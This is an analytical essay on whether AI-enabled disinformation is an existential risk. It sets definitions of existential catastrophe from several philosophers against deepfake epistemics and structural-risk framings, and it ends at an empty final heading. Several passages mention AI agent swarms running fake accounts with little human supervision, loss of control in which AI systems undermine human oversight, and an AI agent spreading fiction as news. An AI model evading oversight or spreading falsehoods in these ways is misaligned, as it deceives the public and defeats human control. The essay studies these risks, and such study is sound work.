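# AI-Enabled Disinformation as an Existential Risk, and How the Claim Compares with Other Catastrophic-Risk Arguments about AI

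## What is being claimed

AI-enabled disinformation is false or misleading content that people use artificial intelligence to make or spread in order to deceive others. Some researchers think that enough of it could leave a society unable to agree on facts, and a few rank that outcome beside nuclear war and climate change as a threat to humanity's existence. Others accept that the harm is real but reject that ranking, because they expect societies to recover or find the evidence weak.

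Misinformation is any false or misleading content, whatever the motives of those who spread it. Disinformation is a narrower category, defined by intent. Someone who forges a recording of a minister and posts it is spreading disinformation, while a voter who believes the recording and passes it on is spreading misinformation, as is a chatbot that invents a statistic. Definitions vary slightly, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) counts as disinformation only what people spread with the intention of causing harm.

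The claim is that AI-enabled disinformation threatens a society's shared epistemics, meaning the institutions, habits and sources of evidence it uses to settle what is true. These include courts, statistical offices, laboratories, newspapers and the ordinary habit of trusting a recording. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "epistemic infrastructure" for much the same thing, and includes the means by which people communicate decisions, resolve disagreements and coordinate a response. Epistemic collapse would mean that a society could no longer settle the factual questions its decisions depend on, such as who won an election or whether a vaccine works. This is a much stronger condition than widespread error. People have always believed many false things, and their societies have mostly kept functioning because some institution could still correct the errors that mattered for a decision.

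Political deception is old. Gabriel and colleagues give an example from ancient Rome, where Octavian smeared Mark Antony with short slogans on coins. Later, editors at newspapers and broadcasters could screen out falsehoods before they reached the public. On the internet anyone can publish, and social media platforms favour posts that draw a reaction, so an emotional falsehood can reach millions of people quickly. Such falsehoods can lead to deaths even without AI. In India, false WhatsApp rumours about child kidnappers played a part in the lynching of 29 innocent people.

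AI makes disinformation cheaper to produce and adds realistic fabricated media, personalised conversation and automated accounts. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can write large quantities of fluent propaganda for very little money. Other generators produce deepfakes, which are synthetic pictures, video or speech that pass for real. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. A chatbot can also argue with people one at a time and answer each person's objections. Older networks of fake accounts could be detected because they repeated a script, but software agents can now run such accounts and vary what they post. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes "swarms" of AI-controlled agents that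 keep stable identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying their tone, and adjust to the replies they get, with hardly any human supervision.

Fakes also affect people who never see one. Once the public knows that convincing forgeries exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend.

It is unclear how much of this potential turns into actual deception. Gabriel and colleagues report that scholars still dispute how common misinformation is on social media and whether it shapes political beliefs any differently from older forms of media influence. Bengio and colleagues point out that getting content in front of people often costs more than making it, in which case cheaper production reduces only the smaller expense.

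### Four claims in one phrase

People who call AI-enabled disinformation an "existential threat" may mean any of four things.

1. Epistemic collapse would itself be an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Herbert Lin (2019) takes this position when he calls information warfare an existential threat "in its own right".

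2. Disinformation makes other existential catastrophes more likely. The usual term for such a condition is an existential risk factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, give the example of a pandemic: quarantine, masks and mass vaccination work only if the public cooperates, and waves of false stories about COVID-19 and its vaccines made cooperation harder. A deadlier virus might meet the same public.

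3. Disinformation could cause a global catastrophe, a very large worldwide harm from which humanity may still recover. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in successive rounds. One anonymous respondent saw no realistic way to keep the effects of "a lack of consensus reality" below the threshold for a catastrophic impact. The remark is one person's and not a finding of the 272-member panel, and it concerns the size of the harm and not its permanence.

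4. Disinformation threatens the existence of something smaller than humanity, such as a democracy. Schroeder and colleagues imagine swarms that feed doubts about electoral commissions, courts and statistics offices until citizens will accept a postponed election or a rejected result.

Disinformation could contribute to harms of very different scale, as a hypothetical case shows. During an epidemic, someone circulates a forged broadcast in which a health minister admits that the vaccine is poisonous. If the government falls and an autocrat uses the disorder to abolish elections, a democracy has ended. If vaccination fails in country after country and tens of millions die, the world has suffered a global catastrophe. If the virus wipes out humanity when vaccination would have stopped it, the forgery has helped cause an existential catastrophe, but the virus is the direct cause. Epistemic collapse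 would itself be the existential catastrophe only if the world's societies permanently lost the ability to establish facts, and with it most of what humanity could have become.

Evidence for one of the claims is therefore often no evidence for another. If a deepfake swung an election, that would matter a great deal to the country concerned, but it would be almost no evidence about the risk of human extinction. To argue that the loss of a democracy threatens humanity's future, someone has to show that the damage would spread across the world and that nobody could later repair it. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2002 article founded the academic study of existential risk, is one of Schroeder's co-authors, yet the title of their article names democracy as the thing under threat.

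The risk-factor claim is the easiest of the four to defend, because almost anything that makes governments worse at their work, such as corruption or a recession, raises the chance that they will mishandle a nuclear crisis or an epidemic. For the same reason, the claim is not very informative without an estimate of how much disinformation raises that chance and how much of the increase comes from AI.

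### Loss of control, misuse and structural risk

Two other arguments dominate the discussion of catastrophic risk from AI. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only by accepting extreme losses. According to Bengio and colleagues, this would require systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree about whether this will happen, and some consider human extinction a plausible result.

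Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. In this context, specialists worry most about engineered pathogens and cyberattacks. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

To classify disinformation among AI risks, most later writers use vocabulary from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Zwetsloot and Dafoe, both then affiliated with the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, objected to sorting every AI risk into accidents and misuse. An accident is a harm that follows when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Loss of control is mostly an extreme kind of accident, and Bengio and colleagues classify it under "malfunctions". Misuse is harm caused by someone who abuses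 the system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, in which a technology changes people's surroundings and incentives so that harm follows even though the machines work as designed and nobody abuses them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent but disputed reading of the war's origins, this helped to push states that thought they were defending themselves into a general war, even though the trains worked well. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offer a test, which is to ask whether the danger would have been much smaller if one person in the story had behaved differently. If it would have been about the same, the cause is structural. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to find out why the slope had become so steep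 than to look for the event that set it off.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use deepfakes as an example of misuse, which is correct by definition because disinformation requires someone who intends to deceive. Removing the forger would prevent a particular forged recording, but it might not stop the wider flow of forgeries. Schroeder and colleagues observe that fake accounts inflate the engagement figures from which platforms earn their revenue, so platforms have a financial reason to leave them alone. Under those conditions, another operator can replace one who is banned. The liar's dividend is even harder to attribute to one person, because a politician who disowns a true recording relies on a general awareness of fakes that no single forger created.

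Sometimes false information spreads without anyone intending to deceive. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that collects social media posts, takes in a fictional story about a company's coming collapse, and reports it as news. Other AI systems then spread the report further. Strictly speaking, this is misinformation rather than disinformation, but it is just as misleading to a reader trying to find out whether the company is solvent.

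Disinformation is therefore both a misuse risk and a structural risk. A misuse account explains who started a particular campaign, while a structural account explains why campaigns keep succeeding and why their effects accumulate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly traces what it calls epistemic erosion to both intentional misuse and pressures that no particular agent directs. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats structural risk as overlapping with the other two categories and warns that its boundaries are vague if the term is reserved for cases where structural causes matter most.

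Any argument for epistemic collapse depends mostly on the structural half. A single campaign, however skilful, seems unlikely to destroy a society's ability to settle facts, but many campaigns might if the platforms rewarded them and the public gradually stopped believing anything.

### What depends on the classification

Research funding depends partly on which of these claims is made. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen restate the common argument that an existential risk need not be probable to deserve a great deal of work, because even a small chance of an enormous loss is a large expected loss. By this count, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, not including the generations that would never be born. If epistemic collapse is an existential catastrophe, the argument applies directly to research on disinformation. If disinformation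 is a risk factor, the argument applies only to the extent that disinformation adds to other dangers. If it endangers particular democracies, work on it competes for funds with work on corruption, voter suppression and other threats to them. Lists of priorities already reflect such judgements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a chapter on risk assessment with five headings, and loss of control is the only specific danger among them.

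Whether a danger comes from one model or builds up across many also affects how well AI companies' safety rules work. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated what Bengio and colleagues call Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which set out how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. These frameworks commonly rely on testing, and if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, the company adds safeguards or restricts access. This approach suits a danger that a single model can introduce, such as expert help with a pathogen, but is poorly suited to the slow erosion of shared knowledge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that no single deployment of AI fundamentally undermines shared knowledge and that the damage comes from the collective effect of many. If so, every company could pass its own tests while the total damage kept growing.

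Laws based on the misuse view would target different people from laws based on the structural view. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that framing risks as misuse or accidents focuses policy on the last step before the harm, where the natural remedies are to punish the culprit, restrict an obviously dangerous tool or write ethical guidelines for engineers. A structural diagnosis shifts the focus to the platforms. Schroeder and colleagues want continuous detection of coordinated fake accounts, with public audits, and would remove non-compliant platforms from app stores and advertising markets. They concede that a government could use such a mandate against platforms it dislikes.

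The term "systemic risk" has more than one meaning. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for dangers that follow from the widespread deployment of AI across society, while the European Union's AI Act applies nearly the same phrase to models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". A gradual loss of trust in recordings fits the first meaning, but it fits the second only where someone can trace the harm to particular models.

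The supposed size of the threat also affects which remedies look acceptable. A government that believed humanity's survival was at stake might accept controls on speech that it would have a strong reason to refuse if it feared only for its democracy, because the controls would themselves damage democracy.

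## What the definitions of existential risk imply

Philosophers have proposed several definitions of existential catastrophe, and these differ on whether the term covers a society that loses its ability to settle facts for a generation and then recovers.

In a hypothetical example, most countries can no longer settle contested facts from 2040 onward. Losing candidates reject election results and their supporters believe them. Half the public ignores what the courts find, and hardly anyone trusts the health ministry's figures. Governments weaken, because it is hard to raise taxes or run a vaccination campaign when nobody agrees on the numbers. There is no great war or famine, and few people die as a result. Around 2070 new institutions earn enough trust to settle disputes, and the world gradually returns to where it would have been without the breakdown. This example is called the thirty-year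 breakdown in the rest of this section.

### Permanent loss of potential

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) classified risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity ("endurable" or "terminal"). Car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. A risk is existential if it is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". "Terminal" therefore covers more than death, and Bostrom's examples for a single person include life imprisonment.

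By this standard the thirty-year breakdown is global but endurable. Bostrom classes two similar cases, a transitory worldwide "dark ages" and a decade-long Nazi-style Reich, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from either.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, extended the grid's scope beyond "global" to "trans-generational", which means numerous generations, and "pan-generational", which means all or almost all future generations. Severity can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing, and a crushing harm causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. An existential risk must be both pan-generational and crushing. It threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom divides such risks into four classes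 using the term "technological maturity", which means a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Civilisation may collapse and never recover, level off far below maturity, or go through an endless cycle of collapse and recovery.
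- Flawed realization: humanity becomes technologically mature, but the result is dismal and nobody can put it right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and later ruins them permanently.

The thirty-year breakdown fits none of the four classes, because humanity resumes its progress in 2070. If the recovery never came, it would be permanent stagnation. Bostrom thinks we might expect people to rebuild civilisation eventually even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why people would not rebuild. Anyone who calls epistemic collapse an existential catastrophe likewise has to explain why people would not recover from it.

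In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would destroy that potential, and so would an unrecoverable global collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. Ord explicitly excludes "new dark ages" from his subject, terrible though they would be, and the years from 2040 to 2070 would be such a dark age.

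Ord also sets a condition that is hard for any slow-moving harm to meet. He takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum, in a passage that Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes and rejects in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. If the world never recovered from the breakdown, nobody could name the day the catastrophe happened. Someone might choose the moment when recovery became impossible, but if trust declined a little every year, there may have been no such moment. Humanity could then have lost its potential without having suffered a catastrophe in Ord's sense. This looks like a fault in the wording, since the loss would be just as great as if it had happened overnight.

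### Disputes about potential and permanence

*Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) argues that no facts can settle what "potential" means. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to move beyond human biology, measure potential by things like productivity, growth and information processing. An anarcho-primitivist might say that life will fulfil its potential when people return to hunting and gathering. Others would measure progress by happiness.

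The disagreement affects whether a permanent breakdown counts as an existential catastrophe. If, after 2040, engineers still trusted their own measurements and technology kept improving, but the public never again agreed on who won an election, the world might still reach technological maturity. It would then not be a case of stagnation. It would count as flawed realization only if the flaw were dismal enough, which depends on how much one values self-government and true belief. Someone who cared only about material comfort might see no catastrophe. Better evidence about disinformation would not resolve this, because the two sides could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about how bad it was.

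Other critics object to the values behind the concept. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, complain that the field is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach" that defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value instead of by human extinction. Beard and Torres (2024) trace the field's first phase to transhumanism and its second to longtermism, which they describe as an ethical view concerned with creating as much value as possible.

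*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects instead that Bostrom sets the bar needlessly high and so relegates mass suffering to a lesser category. The thirty-year breakdown illustrates the objection, since billions of people would live worse lives and "endurable" is a cold word for that. But Bostrom says explicitly that an endurable risk need not be acceptable or minor. His grid separates harms by whether humanity can recover from them, and a government could have excellent reasons to prevent a recoverable one.

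Torres also finds the word "permanent" too strong, because it excludes a disaster that cripples civilisation for millions or even billions of years before a recovery. Thirty years is far shorter than that. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and the breakdown lasts for 900 million of them, most of humanity's future on Earth would effectively be lost. Bostrom's phrase "all, or almost all, future generations" largely meets the objection.

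Torres's more useful criticism here is that the grid itself mixes two independent measures. Personal, local and global describe how far a harm extends in space, while trans-generational describes how long it lasts. A heritable mutation, for example, may affect one person today and many descendants later. Torres would therefore define an existential risk as a catastrophe that is global in space, trans-generational in time and terminal in intensity. The thirty-year breakdown would not meet this definition, because it is global but neither trans-generational nor terminal.

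A definition of existential catastrophe must also specify who has to survive. If it meant the extinction of our species, it would include a future in which humans slowly evolved into something wiser and kinder. Defining it as the end of intelligent life from Earth would exclude a future in which artificial minds killed all humans and then flourished. Torres tentatively defines the victims as the present population or any future population that we care about, which reintroduces the dispute about values.

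### Expected value

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) describe a case that Bostrom's definition handles badly. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, since people should try to prevent it for all the usual reasons. Yet if humanity escapes, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential is a matter of degree, and they define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probability.

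This definition can include the thirty-year breakdown. In an example with invented numbers, a flourishing long-term future is worth 100 units, and a failed future or extinction is worth 0. In 2039 humanity has an 80% chance of flourishing, so the expected value of its future is 80. The breakdown begins in 2040. Because societies in this condition seldom recover, the chance of flourishing falls to 30% and the expected value to 30, a loss of 62.5%. Then the unlikely recovery happens, and by 2070 the expected value is back at 80.

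Cotton-Barratt and Ord would class what happened in 2040 as an existential catastrophe. They would call the recovery an "existential eucatastrophe", meaning an event after which there is much more expected value than before. Under Bostrom's definition, there was no existential catastrophe, because humanity permanently lost very little.

How large a "large fraction" has to be makes a difference. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the condition a mathematical form, and it is easiest to read in simplified notation. According to one of the definitions that Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

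V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X))

Here V is the expected value of humanity's future before the event, V(C) is its expected value given the event, and V(X) is its expected value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The fraction α sets how large the loss must be relative to the loss from extinction. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. In the example, the breakdown lowers expected value by 50 units, and extinction would lower it by 80. The breakdown counts if α is 50%, because the loss only has to exceed 40, but not if α is 90%, because the loss would then have to exceed 72. The chance of flourishing therefore has to fall below 40% if α is 50%, and below 8% if α is 90%.

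The thirty bad years hardly affect the result. Bostrom's most conservative estimate of what is at stake assumes that the Earth remains habitable for at least another billion years, and thirty years is three millionths of 1% of that. Nearly all the loss comes from the possibility that the world will never recover. If the chance of flourishing had fallen only from 80% to 78%, the loss would have been 2.5%, and the breakdown would not have qualified under either standard, however much people suffered during it.

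#### Judging before or after the outcome

Greaves distinguishes definitions based on the loss an event actually caused from definitions based on the loss it could be expected to cause. The breakdown may have been an existential catastrophe under the second kind of definition but was not one under the first, although nobody could have been sure of that in 2040.

A definition based on outcomes has the strange consequence that an act of kindness can be an existential catastrophe. Greaves imagines helping somebody across the road, which happens to change which people are later born and so leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later. A single forged recording could also be an existential catastrophe if it happened to set off a disastrous chain of events. Greaves is not sure that it is wrong to count such acts as catastrophes, since doing so would not give anyone a reason to spend heavily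 on preventing people from crossing roads. A definition could exclude them by requiring that the harm follow from the act in a reasonably predictable way, but it would then be close to a definition based on prospects.

She also tests whether "potential" can define existential catastrophe without appealing to expected value. If humanity's potential is the best future that remains possible, then hardly anything reduces it. Her example is a dictatorship with a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out and a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future is still available, yet the takeover surely counts as an existential catastrophe.

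Alternatively, potential might mean the expected value of the future if humanity takes the best possible course from now on. On this reading, the thirty-year breakdown would reduce humanity's potential by almost nothing, because people who behaved as well as they could would start rebuilding their courts and statistics offices immediately. Greaves rejects this reading because it leaves out catastrophes that consist largely in people failing to act well, such as a permanent dictatorship. Epistemic collapse would be another such catastrophe. She concludes that the sensible reading of "potential" is equivalent to expected value.

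### Is the expected-value definition too broad?

The obvious worry is that the definition counts narrow escapes as catastrophes. Readers discussing *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* on the online forum LessWrong raised this about a past event that might have wiped out humanity but did not. One doubted that such an event had caused the loss of most expected value. Another answered that if extinction was highly probable at the time, a matching share of the future's expected value had been lost then. The same disagreement could arise over the breakdown in 2071, with one side pointing to the recovery and the other to how unlikely it had been.

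This difference matters little in practice, because an "existential risk" is not the same thing as an "existential catastrophe". Everyone cited here judges risks by what people know beforehand. Bostrom's 2002 article counts the first atomic explosion as an existential risk because there was some concern at the time that it would ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that this was impossible. In the invented example, the chance of a failed future rises from 20% to 70% in 2040, which is an enormous existential risk on Bostrom's definition as well. A government that accepted either definition would have the same reason to do everything it could to bring about a recovery. The definitions would differ only in 2071, over what to call the outcome.

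Greaves describes another way the definition might be too broad. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, after which life returns to normal. The loss of value could be as great as in human extinction, even though the world after 2200 is no worse. Anyone who wants to exclude such cases can require the loss to be permanent, and Greaves sees some reason to do so because the realistic cases all involve lasting losses. The thirty-year breakdown could not qualify through suffering alone unless it had an unimaginably large number of victims.

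A careless version of the definition would also count some bad news as an existential catastrophe. Suppose a commission reports in 2050 that the damage to shared epistemics is irreversible. Anyone who updates on the report will sharply lower their estimate of the future's value, even though the report destroyed nothing. Greaves's remedy is to count only what an event would cause, not what it reveals. This is called counterfactual imaging, as opposed to conditioning, which is ordinary updating on evidence. The report does not qualify under this approach because it causes very little, but the breakdown it describes could still qualify.

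Epistemic collapse makes it especially hard to choose which probabilities to use. If they depend on somebody's evidence, it matters whose evidence and when. People living through the breakdown might have good reason, given the doctored reports they receive, to believe that recovery was close. By 2050 everyone knows that the breakdown has happened, so their probabilities already include it and the event no longer lowers expected value. Greaves says of a similar case that one should perhaps ask whether the event was a catastrophe relative to the probabilities that held before it occurred. For the breakdown, this means using the evidence of 2039, which also has the advantage of not yet being corrupted by the disinformation.

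Greaves also considers a version that needs no single event. It compares the expected value of the future at two dates, using objective chances instead of anyone's evidence, which suits gradual decline. If the expected value fell by 5% a year, to take another invented figure, no one year would come close to a catastrophe, but more than half the value would be gone after 14 years and 79% after 30. However, whether a decline counts as an existential catastrophe then depends partly on which two dates one picks.

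On balance the definition is not too broad, because losing half the expected value of humanity's future is a demanding standard that most wars, epidemics and recessions would not come near. Its weakness is that the classification depends heavily on one number. If the breakdown lowers the chance of flourishing from 80% to 30%, it is an existential catastrophe on the 50% standard. If the chance falls only to 60%, the loss is 25% and the breakdown does not qualify. Nobody has measured the chance that a society would recover from a worldwide epistemic collapse, so proponents and sceptics can each reach the conclusion they want by assuming a suitable figure. Anyone who relies on expected value should therefore give their estimate of the chance of recovery and their reasons for it.

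### Changing one feature at a time

The example lasts a limited time, reaches most countries and causes few deaths. The table shows what happens when these features change one at a time. The last column applies a threshold that some forecasters use for a global catastrophe, the death of 10% of the world's population.

| Version of the breakdown | Permanent loss of potential? | Large loss of expected value? | At least 10% of people dead? |
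|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty years, most countries, few deaths | No | Only if recovery looked unlikely at the start | No |
| The same, but it never ends | Yes, if the loss is drastic | Yes, if the loss is drastic | No |
| Thirty years, every country | No | Only if recovery looked unlikely at the start | No |
| Thirty years, one country | No | Almost certainly not | No |
| Thirty years, one billion deaths | No | Only if recovery looked unlikely at the start | Yes |
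| Nobody survives | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether a breakdown counts as an existential catastrophe depends most on how long it lasts. One that never ended would fall under what Bostrom called a "crunch" in 2002, in which human life continues but humanity can never develop as it might have done. The loss would still have to be drastic. If countries argued forever about their election results but were otherwise rich and peaceful, they would be permanently worse off but would not have lost most of their potential. An argument that a collapse could be permanent therefore does not show that it would be severe enough to be existential.

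On Bostrom's definition, a breakdown that reaches more countries is still not existential if humanity recovers. He says explicitly that a dark age can cover the whole global community and still be endurable. A breakdown in a single country is local, and even if that country never recovered, the rest of humanity could continue. Reach matters indirectly, because countries whose institutions still work can help rebuild the others. Suppose the chance of flourishing falls to 60% if some countries escape the breakdown and to 30% if none does. On the 50% standard, the breakdown would then be an existential catastrophe only if it spread to every country.

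More deaths would make the breakdown far worse without making it existential. Bostrom relies on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between the first two is greater. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was much greater, because only the last outcome ends human history. So if officials mishandled an epidemic during the breakdown and a billion people died, it would still not be an existential catastrophe, provided humanity recovered. At the extreme, though, the death toll would affect recovery, because a world that had lost 99% of its people could hardly be back to normal by 2070.

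The original example also shows a limitation of counting deaths. If a global catastrophe must kill at least 10% of the world's population, which today means over 800 million people, the thirty-year breakdown does not qualify. Most people who lived through it would find that absurd. The breakdown does fit Bostrom's category of global endurable risks, which has no minimum number of deaths and includes worldwide recessions. Two researchers might therefore agree about all the effects of an epistemic collapse and still disagree about whether it is a global catastrophic risk, because one of them counts only deaths.

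### The breakdown as a risk factor

Even if the thirty-year breakdown is not an existential catastrophe, it could be an existential risk factor by making such a catastrophe more likely while it lasts. Ord measures a risk factor as the probability of an existential catastrophe with the factor present minus the probability with it absent or at its lowest achievable level.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause is normally 0.1% a year, and that it doubles to 0.2% during the breakdown because weak governments cope badly with nuclear crises and epidemics. A thirty-year breakdown would then raise the total chance over that period from about 3% to about 5.8%. The catastrophe, if it happened, would be permanent even though the breakdown was temporary.

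Estimating AI's share of this risk requires two more probabilities. Suppose the chance of the breakdown is 20% with AI-enabled disinformation and 15% without it. The disinformation then adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a breakdown. Since a breakdown adds 2.9 points of existential risk, the disinformation adds about 0.14 of a percentage point, or roughly one chance in 700. That would still be very large for a danger to all of humanity. If the breakdown raised the yearly risk by a tenth instead of doubling it, the added risk would be closer to one in 7,000. All of these inputs are made up, and real ones would be very hard to obtain.

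Simply comparing probabilities can also mislead. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the two categories differ in any important way. If a factor Y makes a catastrophe X more probable, then X also makes Y more probable, because both statements mean that the two tend to occur together. The algebra is right, but it shows that correlation is not enough to identify a risk factor.

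War illustrates this because it both produces propaganda and brings dangers of its own. Suppose war and peace are equally likely, the chance of an existential catastrophe is 20% in war and 5% in peace, and a breakdown changes neither figure. Suppose also that a breakdown occurs in 80% of wars and 20% of periods of peace. The chance of catastrophe is then 17% when there is a breakdown and 8% when there is none. An analyst who compared only these two figures would wrongly attribute the difference of nine percentage points to the breakdown.

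Greaves's distinction between what an event causes and what it merely reveals also applies here. The right comparison is between the world with the breakdown and the same world without it, holding the war or peace fixed. In this example, the difference is zero. To show that disinformation is an existential risk factor, one has to show how it would make a pandemic, a nuclear crisis or some other danger worse.

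The same post points out that something can be both an existential risk and a risk factor, and gives climate change as an example. Epistemic collapse could also be both. A permanent breakdown might itself be an existential catastrophe, while one that ended in 2070 could affect humanity's survival only through what happened while it lasted.

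## Whether epistemic collapse would itself be an existential catastrophe

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on cyber policy, claims that a breakdown of shared epistemics could be an existential catastrophe even if it never led to a nuclear war or an epidemic. In *A new abnormal* (January 2019), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists named two existential threats, nuclear weapons and climate change, and described information warfare as making both worse. Five months later Lin, a member of the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, went further than his colleagues and argued that information warfare had become a third existential threat.

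Lin uses "information warfare" to mean hostile activity that falls short of war in the legal sense and uses digital media to manipulate what people believe. AI is only part of it. GZERO Media's *The Fake News Atom Bomb* lists the causes he gives, which include computer-generated voices and images, echo chambers, search engines that rank answers by popularity, and the use of personal data to target susceptible people.

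His case can take the form of six premises and a conclusion:

1. Information warfare will keep growing, and societies will not develop adequate defences.
2. People who regularly take in falsehoods lose confidence in the institutions that govern and inform them.
3. Once enough people have lost that confidence, reason and evidence no longer guide public debate, and democratic self-government fails.
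4. This happens all over the world. *(Worldwide reach)*
5. Societies never recover, or have hardly any chance of recovering. *(Permanence)*
6. The worldwide, permanent loss destroys most of what humanity could have become. *(Both)*

Therefore information warfare could cause an existential catastrophe without any help from nuclear weapons or climate change.

Lin's summary of his article covers the first four premises but not how long the "global information dystopia" would last. The last two premises are necessary because Bostrom and Ord reserve the term "existential catastrophe" for a lasting and drastic loss.

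Assuming that epistemic collapse would be worldwide is already a large step. Lin's prediction was narrower. In the abstract of a 2017 talk, reproduced in *Cyber-enabled Information Warfare in Canberra* (2017), he warned that without better defences, debate in "free and democratic societies" would lose its grounding in reason and objective reality, which he called the end of the Enlightenment. Many people live under governments that have never allowed free debate. The failure of every democracy would be a terrible loss, but it would not necessarily stop scientists elsewhere from doing good research.

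Some of Lin's examples show only that disinformation is a risk factor. GZERO Media reports his concerns that it could make wars more likely, undermine public health and persuade people that climate change is a hoax. The claim that information warfare is an existential threat in itself depends on his statement to CSO, a computer security trade publication, that information warfare taken to its extreme "threatens civilization as we know it".

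The comparison with the Enlightenment also gives a reason to doubt that an epistemic collapse would be permanent. The Enlightenment began in societies that did not yet have its habits of free inquiry, so people have developed those habits at least once without inheriting them and might do so again.

### How forged recordings weaken evidence

Lin's argument also depends on how falsehoods would destroy confidence, since people have always heard lies. Philosophers have focused on recordings, which people use to check what others tell them.

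Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. He uses a definition by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, on which a signal R carries the information that S is true if and only if

P(R given S) > P(R given not S)

A signal carries information that S is true only if it is more likely when S is true than when S is false, and it carries more information when the difference is larger. *Deepfakes*, Cavedon-Taylor's survey of the philosophical debate, repeats Fallis's comparison with coral snakes, whose red, yellow and black stripes are a sign that they are venomous. If harmless king snakes with similar stripes become more common, the stripes become a less reliable sign of venom, even though coral snakes are as venomous as before.

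The same thing can happen to a video. In an example with invented numbers, a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe. If he did, there is a 20% chance that someone filmed it and released the video. A forger may also release a convincing fake, and is equally likely to do so whether the minister is guilty or innocent. The table shows how confident the viewer should be that the minister took the bribe after she sees a video, if she cannot tell real ones from forgeries.

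| Chance that someone releases a forgery | Chance of a video if he is guilty | Chance of a video if he is innocent | Viewer's confidence in his guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.1% | 0.1% | 96% |
| 5% | 24% | 5% | 35% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 12% |

A genuine video is as accurate in the last row as in the first, but it is almost useless to the viewer. She therefore misses out on true beliefs she would once have formed, even if no forgery fools her. But she ends up roughly where she started, at 10%, and could still find out the truth in other ways, such as through an auditor's examination of the minister's bank accounts.

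In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), Regina Rini predicts more serious damage. She thinks recordings act as a backstop for testimony, the things people learn by being told. A tape can prove that a politician lied. People also take more care to speak truthfully when they know someone may be filming them. The liar's dividend would weaken both effects.

On Rini's view, someone who watches a video more or less sees the event and does not have to trust the person who filmed it. Once deepfakes are common, the viewer has to trust whoever made the video or work out how likely it is to be forged, so the video is no longer an independent check on what people say. Rini doubts that society could simply return to its habits from before recordings existed, because it now faces so many deliberate deceivers.

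Even if Rini is right about recordings, losing trustworthy ones would fall well short of Lin's dystopia. Photography spread only from the 1840s, after the Enlightenment, and by then courts, parliaments and scientific societies had long relied on witnesses, documents and repeated experiments. Without trustworthy recordings it would be harder to catch liars, but those other methods would still exist. Whether they would be enough depends on how well institutions could cope with the number of modern deceivers.

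### Habgood-Coote's reply

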